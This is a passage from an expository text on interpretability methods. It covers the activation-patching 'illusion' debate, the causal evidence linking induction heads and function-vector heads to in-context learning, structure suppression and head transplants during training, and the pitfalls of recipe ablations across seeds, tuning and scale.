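Unit h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so only h3 copies the input to the output. We can patch a run with input 1, where the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5), along the diagonal between h1 and h2. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the patch splits that difference equally, adding 2 to each unit. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

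The patch uses the variation in h1 to activate h2, which never changes in ordinary use. The patched network then behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, which would wrongly suggest that the diagonal carries the input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They looked for a direction that represents the order of the two names, which the model uses to choose between them. They searched in the eighth layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name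 on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

As with h1, most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, so Makelov and colleagues consider that direction genuine.

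#### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. Their example is h3, which everyone agrees does the copying in the small network. They calculate that removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect, so h3 would fail the test.

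The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in the small network, because only one combination of its hidden units affects the output. By the same calculation, the suspicious diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 keeps. If the remaining part of each direction is rescaled to full length, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, both keep their whole effect. The test is less limited in GPT-2, where the MLP's 3,072 units feed into 768 outputs, so many more combinations matter.

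Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that accounts for nearly half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

The two sides disagree over the word, but both conclude that the model does not store the order of the names in this MLP. The learned direction alone would have been evidence that it does.

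*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the MLP, patching the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation had an effect of −8%, so the rest must have contributed about −55%.

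Training can select such parts. Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the desired output more likely, with no penalty for exceeding what the model would do by itself. In one small model that judges film reviews, a direction trained this way changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess at the last state before the output. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. This requires no training, so it gives a baseline for what the model itself does there.

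## Induction heads and in-context learning: one causal claim under several tests

Researchers have used nearly every method described so far to test whether induction heads, a type of attention head, are the main cause of in-context learning in language models. Different teams have recorded when the heads appear, removed them from trained models, held parts of them fixed during training, and changed the training data to produce fewer or more of them. Their answers differ, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings.

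### What an induction head does

In-context learning is a model's use of information in the prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its parameters. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can continue with "Cairo", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals.

If a text mentions "vintage cars" and the word "vintage" appears again a few sentences later, an induction head puts most of its attention on the token after the first "vintage" and makes "cars" more likely as the next token. This rule, [A][B] … [A] → [B], works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

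The rule needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "cars" also stores the fact that "vintage" came just before. The induction head in a later layer matches the current "vintage" with that record and copies "cars" forward.

To find induction heads, researchers feed a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head's induction score, or prefix-matching score, is the average share of its attention that each token in the repeat gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score measures only where attention goes, so a head can score highly without contributing much to the output.

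### The original case

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They followed 34 models through training and measured how much easier prediction gets as a text goes on:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

(They subtracted in the opposite order, and the name comes from later work.) Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, averaged over many texts. A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable with the longer context.

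In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period early in training, and most of the improvement in this measure came in the same period. This coincidence alone shows only an association, and neither change clearly came first. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, and the timing of the improvement changed to match. This is better evidence because it comes from an intervention, although a new architecture could also affect the improvement in other ways.

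In another test, removing induction heads from small trained models sharply reduced in-context learning. The ablation shows that those finished models relied on induction heads for in-context learning as measured here. It does not show that larger models do, or that the heads were needed for anything else to develop.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for two claims: that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For large models, they rated the evidence for the second claim as medium and correlational.

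Keeping the two claims apart matters even in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an experiment that zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the damage to in-context copying with the damage from removing random heads. It concludes that induction circuits contribute, but zeroing the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm or more.

### Removing the heads from larger models

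Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, extended the ablation to Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They used the other meaning of in-context learning, few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task after a few worked examples in the prompt.

In one task, the model had to label a string of four letters "Foo" if it alternated two letters, as in "XHXH", and "Bar" if it was random. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy after ten examples.

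| What they disabled | In 1% of heads | In 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| The top induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Only the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

The experiment in the third row stopped each token from attending to tokens that came after earlier tokens similar to it, and left the rest of the head working. This caused most of the damage that removing the heads entirely did, so the damage came largely from losing the induction pattern.

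With a matched control and a more selective intervention, this looks like a strong case, but it is still unclear whether the heads matter because they perform induction or because some of them also have another function.

### Ablation with exclusion

Function-vector heads do that other job. They carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "name the capital". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and one Llama 2 model).

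To score a head, they averaged its output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples ("Greece: Beijing, China: Athens"), so that the examples no longer showed what the task was, and inserted the head's average output:

function-vector score = P(right answer | shuffled examples, average inserted) − P(right answer | shuffled examples)

The score therefore comes from a restoring test. A head scores highly if its usual output helps the model do the task when the examples are useless.

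The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads on either score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also reduce the model's ability to represent the task.

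Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by ablation with exclusion. When they removed either induction heads or function-vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for the other type and took the next one on the list.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, but only 40% after a researcher removes its ten strongest induction heads. Two of the ten are also function-vector heads. If the researcher keeps those two, removes the next two strongest induction heads instead, and accuracy falls only to 59%, then most of the original 20-point drop depended on the two function-vector heads.

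The real results followed this pattern. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But in models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two types had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

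Two precautions make these results more credible. As in Huang's audit, Yin and Steinhardt used separate data to choose the heads and to test the ablations, and their test data came from 19 other tasks. They also replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, and got similar results with other replacements.

Exclusion shows that larger models can do without their *pure* induction heads as long as the function-vector heads are intact. Neither ablation removes the heads that do both jobs, so the experiment cannot show which of their jobs matters. Crosbie and Shutova's selective intervention suggests that the induction pattern itself matters on at least some tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can copy the answers "Foo" and "Bar" from the prompt, but not "Cairo".

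### Two measures that reverse the ranking

Yin and Steinhardt ran the same ablations with both meanings of in-context learning as the outcome:

| Outcome | Removing induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | Removing function-vector heads, sparing induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same effect as removing random heads | Large drop |
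| Token-loss difference, models above 345 million parameters | Larger effect | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows with size |

Someone who measured only the first outcome would call function-vector heads the cause of in-context learning, but would choose induction heads after measuring only the second. Yin and Steinhardt think most of their disagreement with earlier work comes from measuring different outcomes.

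The reversal makes sense given how often text repeats itself. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in a large training set completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. The 500th token has ten times as much earlier text to copy from as the 50th, so copying lowers the loss more there. When the study left out positions that copying could predict, the measure no longer showed a sudden improvement early in training. Much of the coincidence that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore between heads that copy and a measure that improves with copying.

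### Did one kind of head grow out of the other?

Even if induction heads do little for few-shot accuracy in a finished model, they could have been necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head made the opposite change.

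Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first, the precursor hypothesis, is that learning induction first makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The second is that these heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve more purposes. They favour the first because function-vector heads that do little induction are important too, which would be odd if the combination were what mattered. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the precursor hypothesis does not explain.

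The order of appearance fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, for several reasons:

- Both kinds of head may depend on something else that develops first, such as previous-token heads.
- Function-vector scores may be late to rise because of how they are calculated. If a model has not yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, no head can make it give that answer, so a head that already represents the task would score close to zero.
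- Training may have converted induction heads because they were available. Without them, other heads might have taken on the same job.

The third possibility would remain even if we knew that a particular head had changed from one role to the other. To test whether induction heads are a necessary precursor, a researcher would have to train two models from the same starting point on the same data, prevent induction heads from forming in one, and check whether function-vector heads still form there. Yin and Steinhardt suggest such an experiment as future work.

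### Clamping during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, but only in small transformers with two attention layers. The model received two labeled images, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, and had to supply the matching label. Because the labels changed randomly between sequences, the model could succeed only by using the context.

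Several induction heads formed in the second layer. Head 3 appeared first and became the strongest. Removing it from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about 1%, from nearly 100%. Removing all the other second-layer heads instead left accuracy at about 98%. The weaker heads could together make up for the loss of Head 3, even though it was nearly sufficient without them. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on ablations that remove heads.

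To test whether the network needed several heads during training, the researchers used clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They retrained the network from the same starting parameters once for each second-layer head, with the other second-layer heads turned off. Every head learned the task alone, though more slowly than the full set. The other heads therefore did not need Head 3 to learn the task, although it normally emerged first.

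The order in which the heads emerged also did not reliably indicate how fast each could learn. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have sped up Head 1's development in the full network. Head 3 was not necessary for that development, since Head 1 also learned without it.

#### Why the heads appear suddenly

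Clamping also helped to explain the abrupt drop in loss when induction heads form. Singh and colleagues compare it to learning three quantities that matter only through their product. In a version with single numbers, the loss is ½(T − abc)², where T is the target, and each training step changes *a* in proportion to:

(T − abc) × bc

If T is 1 and all three numbers start at 0.1, this comes to about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 instead, it is 0.9, so *a* increases 90 times as fast. When *b* and *c* are not fixed, all three numbers barely change for a long time and then increase quickly together.

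The network's three parts were the previous-token operation in the first layer, matching the current item with earlier ones, and copying the label. Supplying the first part from the start shortened the abrupt drop in loss from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When the first two were supplied, the network only had to learn copying, and the loss fell smoothly. Adding more kinds of image slowed the matching, and adding more labels slowed the copying.

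This is direct evidence that one part of a mechanism can help training to find another. It does not show whether a complete induction head similarly helps training to find something beyond induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) looked for anything that helps the induction head itself to form, using a minimal model with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the head. Ablating the others during training slightly sped up the head's formation.

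### Training a model that has little reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment in a language model, but their first attempts to prevent induction heads from forming failed. When they penalised the attention pattern that defines these heads, induction scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because it learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. Checking only the scores would have made the intervention look successful. When they reset every head whose induction score rose above 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

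They then removed the incentive to copy. Their training method, HAPAX, ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", it ignores the errors on the second "cat" and the second "sat" and counts all the others. They trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with HAPAX and one without.

| Result at the end of training | Standard model | HAPAX model |
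|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Choosing the first of five words in a list | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model copied far less, and most of the heads that still had relatively high induction scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to. But function-vector heads developed and remained important for few-shot accuracy. On the harder version of the tasks, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training.

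The last two rows differ because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one is often in the prompt by chance. The standard model scored 64.6% at judging whether a text is positive or negative. When none of the examples had the right label, it scored 2.7%, apparently because it was copying labels from the prompt. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% in that condition.

HAPAX also gave the model fewer tokens to learn from, which could have weakened copying by itself. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained another model while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

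This is good evidence against the strong form of the precursor hypothesis, in which function-vector heads cannot develop until a burst of induction heads has formed. A weaker form is still possible, because one strong induction head and some weak ones did develop, and a small amount of induction might be enough. The main comparison also relies on one pair of runs, though two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored near-repetitions and suppressed copying further, but it discarded 52.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9%. That drop is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned much besides copying from those tokens.

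### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text, frequently at first and then tapering off to none. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The researchers trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with or without the snippets, using the same amount of computation.

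At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more strong induction heads, and in earlier layers, but few-shot performance was about the same. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did better on a set of simple tasks such as picking a word from a list.

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism's signature does not make the model depend on it. Their smaller models support this, but the largest size, the only one where performance clearly differed, does not test it well. The intervention had not strengthened the signature there, since the model without snippets had higher early peaks in induction score and more heads with a positive score. The snippets also replaced natural text and made the models slightly worse at predicting it. On standard benchmarks, the largest natural-text model scored only 1.5 points above the smallest, so those tests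 were unlikely to detect a modest improvement.

They also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, including any that were also function-vector heads, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the score on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Snippets: induction heads | Snippets: random heads |
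|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads always did more harm than removing random ones. Sabry and Belz report that the natural-text models lost the most, and they take this to mean that those models concentrate induction in a few essential heads. This second conclusion is less secure. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order at 0.5 billion parameters, with a loss of 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 with snippets. Removing random heads also raised the smallest model's score by 17%, which suggests a good deal of noise.

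### Grown and looped models

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how its layers are added or reused. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard 36-layer model with two alternatives trained on the same text in the same order. The "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of them, and the copies then trained separately. The "looped" model ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass with the same parameters.

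In all three models, ablation with exclusion produced the same reversal that Yin and Steinhardt found. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, and removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that pure induction heads barely matter for few-shot accuracy therefore may not hold for every architecture.

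The relative harm from removing the two kinds of heads also depended on position in the text. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off as position increased, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Losing induction heads eventually became the more harmful of the two in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard model.

Unlike the heads in the Pythia checkpoints, those in the grown model can also be traced to the heads they were copied from. The 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training came from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from two heads that already had high induction scores before the first duplication. The copies inherited their ancestors' parameters, but it is less clear whether they needed to, since the other two of the 12 came from heads with low scores at the start.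 Resetting the two early induction heads just before the first duplication, and then letting the model grow as usual, would show whether other heads could have taken their place.

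## Training again without a structure or an ingredient

Ablating part of a finished model shows whether the model needs that part to run, but not whether it needed the part to learn. A model can need a part during training and no longer need it afterward, or it can rely on a part that it could have learned without.

A network may need some structures only while it is being trained, and removing them from the finished network would do no harm. Selective neurons may be an example. They can damage the performance of mature networks, but *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found them necessary for a short time early in training.

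Conversely, removing a structure can harm a model that made no use of it, because later layers may still subtract the output it used to produce. Chen and colleagues compare such structures to the human tailbone, which no longer does its old job but has become part of the body around it.

| When the network needs the structure | Ablating the finished model | Training again without it |
|---|---|---|
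| To learn and to run | Harm | Harm |
| Only to learn | No harm | Harm |
| Only to run, because other parts have adapted to it | Harm | No harm |

Training again without a structure or an ingredient can test whether a network needs it to learn a capability, because the new network has a full training run to find another solution. The method takes a lot of compute, since each data point is a training run. It is also hard to apply to structures that emerge during training, such as attention patterns, because a developer has to discourage them and can't just leave them out like a dataset. The network may learn a way around this, as it did when Şahin and colleagues first tried to prevent induction heads.

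### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between an adjective and its noun ("ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests") or a verb and its object ("builds" and "nests"). To measure this syntactic attention structure, Chen and colleagues took the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest link led to the grammatically correct word.

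They measured grammatical ability with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

In ordinary training, the structure appeared abruptly, and the grammar score began its own sharp rise soon afterwards. Both changes were just as abrupt on graded measures, so they were not artefacts of a strict threshold. This order still left open whether the structure helped to produce the grammar, so Chen and colleagues intervened by adding a term to the loss:

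L(x) = L_words(x) + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_words is the usual error on hidden words. The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention that any head gives to the link between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, a negative λ promotes it, and a λ of zero gives ordinary training. The table shows averages over three runs for each setting.

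| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

When the structure was continuously suppressed, neither it nor the grammar score jumped as usual. The structure was therefore necessary for the jump in the grammar score, but not for all grammatical ability, since the suppressed models still scored well above 50%.

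Promoting the structure made the loss much worse and barely changed the grammar score. In those runs, the score also began to jump before the structure had finished growing, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to reach some threshold. They found no significant correlation between the amount of structure and the grammar score across 25 ordinary BERT models trained with different random seeds. A precondition would produce this pattern if every ordinary run passed the threshold, because differences above it would not predict the grammar score. Someone who had only the 25 finished models could easily have dismissed the structure as irrelevant.

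#### What else the penalty might have hit

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may also suppress another factor closely tied to the structure. But they note that the penalty is narrow, and that the jump in grammatical ability still followed the jump in structure when they shifted the structure's timing. This supports a role for the structure or for something closely tied to it.

One candidate is attention to nearby words in general. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. A matched control could penalise attention between words that are equally close but have no direct grammatical link. If the grammar score still jumped, proximity alone would not explain the result.

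#### A short suppression

Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at step 100,000 than ordinary training did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between two strategies. Under suppression, the loss began to drop suddenly at around step 6,000, earlier than usual, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant words. Briefly suppressing the syntactic strategy would let the model start learning this alternative sooner.

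Models that spent too long under suppression never made the usual jump in structure after the penalty ended. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the early drop in loss.

The gain from the short suppression is weak evidence for competition, though. Chen and colleagues tried several durations and chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so part of that run's lead may be luck. The lead had disappeared by step 300,000.

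### The same transition and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suppressed the same structure but measured a different outcome. People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so researchers take each word's surprisal, −log P(word | earlier words), from a language model and check how much it improves a statistical prediction of reading times. As a model trains, this improvement grows up to a point and then levels off or shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

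Earlier work had placed the turning point at about two billion tokens of training. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the sudden emergence of specialised attention heads caused it and that the token count was a coincidence. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed when those heads emerged. In three of four collections of reading times, the turning point moved with the emergence of the heads. However, batch size could have affected the heads and the turning point separately.

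Aoyama and Wilcox's ablations of trained models were inconclusive. They removed heads one at a time to check whether the more syntactic heads, or the heads that copied more, had larger effects on the fit. None of the 200 correlations they calculated, across several models, checkpoints and collections of reading times, remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the correlations tended to have opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia.

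Suppression during training gave clearer results. In two-layer models, penalizing syntactic attention generally improved the final fit to reading times in all four collections, while a similar penalty on copying had mixed effects. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the heads worsen the fit indirectly, because their emergence changes what the model learns afterwards.

Models fit reading times better before the turning point, when they are worse at predicting text, so anything that holds back learning might delay the decline in fit. The penalties did hold the models back, in grammar or in in-context learning. A control penalty that raised the loss by the same amount without targeting either kind of head would test this simpler explanation by showing whether the target matters. The fit still declined in many of the penalised models, perhaps because the suppression was incomplete.

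### Moving a trained head into an earlier checkpoint

Blocking a structure tests whether the network needs it to learn. A researcher can also supply a structure before the network has learned it, to test whether its absence was limiting learning.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with the Mary and John task, which uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, Pythia models wrongly prefer the repeated name for a time. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. The same thing happened in nine more runs with different seeds, data orders or starting parameters.

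In the finished model, one attention head makes the repeated name less likely. At step 2,000 this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final parameters into the step-2,000 model and left the rest of that model unchanged. They did the same at two larger model sizes. Each score below is the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the repeated name's, so a negative score means that the model gives the repeated name a higher probability.

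| Parameters | Early checkpoint | With the transplanted head | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35.3% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 67.9% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 40.5% |

A control transplant of eight other heads together closed between −4.7% and 10.7% of the gap. This shows that the benefit of mature parameters depends on where they are placed. The control is not matched, because it compares eight heads with one and leaves out the heads that most strongly promote the right name.

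In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin inserted the suppressing head's final output, instead of its parameters, into the early 160-million-parameter model, and the score rose by 0.58. Inserting the final output of a different head, chosen because its output was about as large, raised the score by only 0.01.

The transplant tests whether this head is sufficient when the rest of the network is as it was at step 2,000 and can already supply what the head needs to work. The result does not show that a model must develop this head to learn the task. When the researchers replaced the corresponding head's output in the finished one-billion-parameter model with its average, the model still preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The transplant also does not explain why training produced the harmful copying before the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin say that explaining this would require changing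 the data or intervening during training.

Their checkpoints also show that the result of an ablation can depend heavily on when in training it is done. In the 160-million-parameter model, they replaced the activations at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size. This raised the score by 0.92 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. Someone who tested only the early checkpoint would therefore think these activations were harmful, even though they appear essential in the finished model.

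### Leaving one ingredient out of the recipe

Developers often want to know which of their choices made a model better. In a recipe ablation, they train the model again without one ingredient and report how much the score falls. The size of the fall depends on the other ingredients in the recipe.

Suppose a model scores 50 with a basic recipe, 52 with ingredient A added, 51 with ingredient B added, and 70 with both.

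| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 | 51 |
| With A | 52 | 70 |

Adding A alone to the basic recipe raises the score by 2 points, adding B alone raises it by 1, and adding both raises it by 20. Removing A from the full recipe therefore lowers the score by 19 points, and removing B lowers it by 18. These drops add up to 37 points, more than the whole gain, because 17 points of the gain require both ingredients and disappear when either is removed.

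The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this double counting. It averages what each ingredient adds over every possible order of adding them. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes after B, so its share is 10.5. B adds 1 point if it comes first and 18 if it comes after A, so its share is 9.5, and the two shares add up to the joint gain of 20.

But a developer can't use the shares to predict the effect of changing the recipe. Dropping A from the full recipe would lower the score by 19 points, although A's share is only 10.5. Dividing the 17 joint points equally is a convention, because those points require both A and B, just as a fire requires both the match and the oxygen. The calculation also requires a score for every combination of ingredients, which means 1,024 recipes for ten ingredients. With only two ingredients, reporting all four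 scores is more informative than reporting the shares.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch when they measured how much various inventions improved the efficiency of training. They express each improvement as a multiplier, so an invention worth 2× lets a developer reach the same loss with half the computation. When they compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers largely replaced, the gains from individual changes multiplied to 21.7×, but the changes together gave only 7.9×.

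#### Seeds

Two runs of the same recipe also give different scores, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are usually random. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run with an ingredient and one without it has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. The 2-point difference from adding A alone could easily be luck, but the 19-point difference from removing it is too large to be. Averaging nine runs of each recipe reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points. Testing the same two models on more questions would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from training.

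Using the same seed for both runs may help less than one would expect. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, replacing a single row in one batch made otherwise identical runs drift apart. Leaving out a whole ingredient changes far more than one row.

The seed can also determine which component performs a given function. Dahiya and Blondin found that a different head suppressed the repeated name in each of two GPT-2 models from separate training runs. A claim about a particular head may therefore hold for only one run, even if every run develops some head that performs the same function.

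#### Tuning

Developers often tune settings such as the learning rate for the full recipe and then reuse them in every ablation. Suppose removing A lowers the score from 70 to 51, but a new learning rate would raise it to 60. Then 10 of the 19 lost points come from lacking A, and the other 9 come from keeping a learning rate tuned for the recipe with A.

The 19-point and 10-point losses are both causal effects, but of different interventions. Leaving out A lowers the score by 19 points if nothing else changes, and by 10 if the developer adjusts the rest to compensate as well as possible. Li and Janson's optimal ablation is similar to the second intervention, since it uses the replacement value that does the least damage. A developer deciding whether A is worth including should use the 10-point loss.

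Finding the best settings for every version of a recipe can take years. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters), was inherently worse for transformers than another optimiser, Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. They had great difficulty using SGD with batches larger than 128, and they warn that better settings could also shrink some of the gains they measured, including the advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

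### Ablations whose answer changes with scale

Most recipe ablations use small models, because training a large one many times would cost too much. Gundlach and colleagues show why the results may not carry over to larger models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the factor was about 77 at the amounts of computation typical of 2017.

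This follows if the two kinds of network improve at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is a·C^(−α) for the old network and b·C^(−β) for the new one, where C is the amount of computation. Let f(C) be the efficiency gain, so that the new network needs only C/f(C) to match the old one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are the same, the gain is the same at every scale, and an ablation on a small model gives the right answer for a large one. If α is 80% of β, the gain grows in proportion to C^0.2, or about fourfold for every thousandfold increase in computation. An ingredient could even make a small model worse and a large one better, and a developer who tested it only on small models would discard it.

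Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested behaved differently. When the team reversed four changes that developers had made to transformers since 2017, the exponent stayed almost the same. The gains from those changes were small but probably hold at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM, extrapolating to the amount of computation that developers used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of this gain: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The value of both changes depends on the scale of training.

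*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reached a very different conclusion by fitting statistical models to hundreds of published results. It estimated a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, with a negligible contribution from changes in the exponents. In such data, newer methods usually come with more computation, so a gain that grows with computation can look like steady progress from new inventions.

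The experiments separate the two explanations better, because they vary the method and the amount of computation independently. But their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation, and a small error in an exponent would change it greatly.

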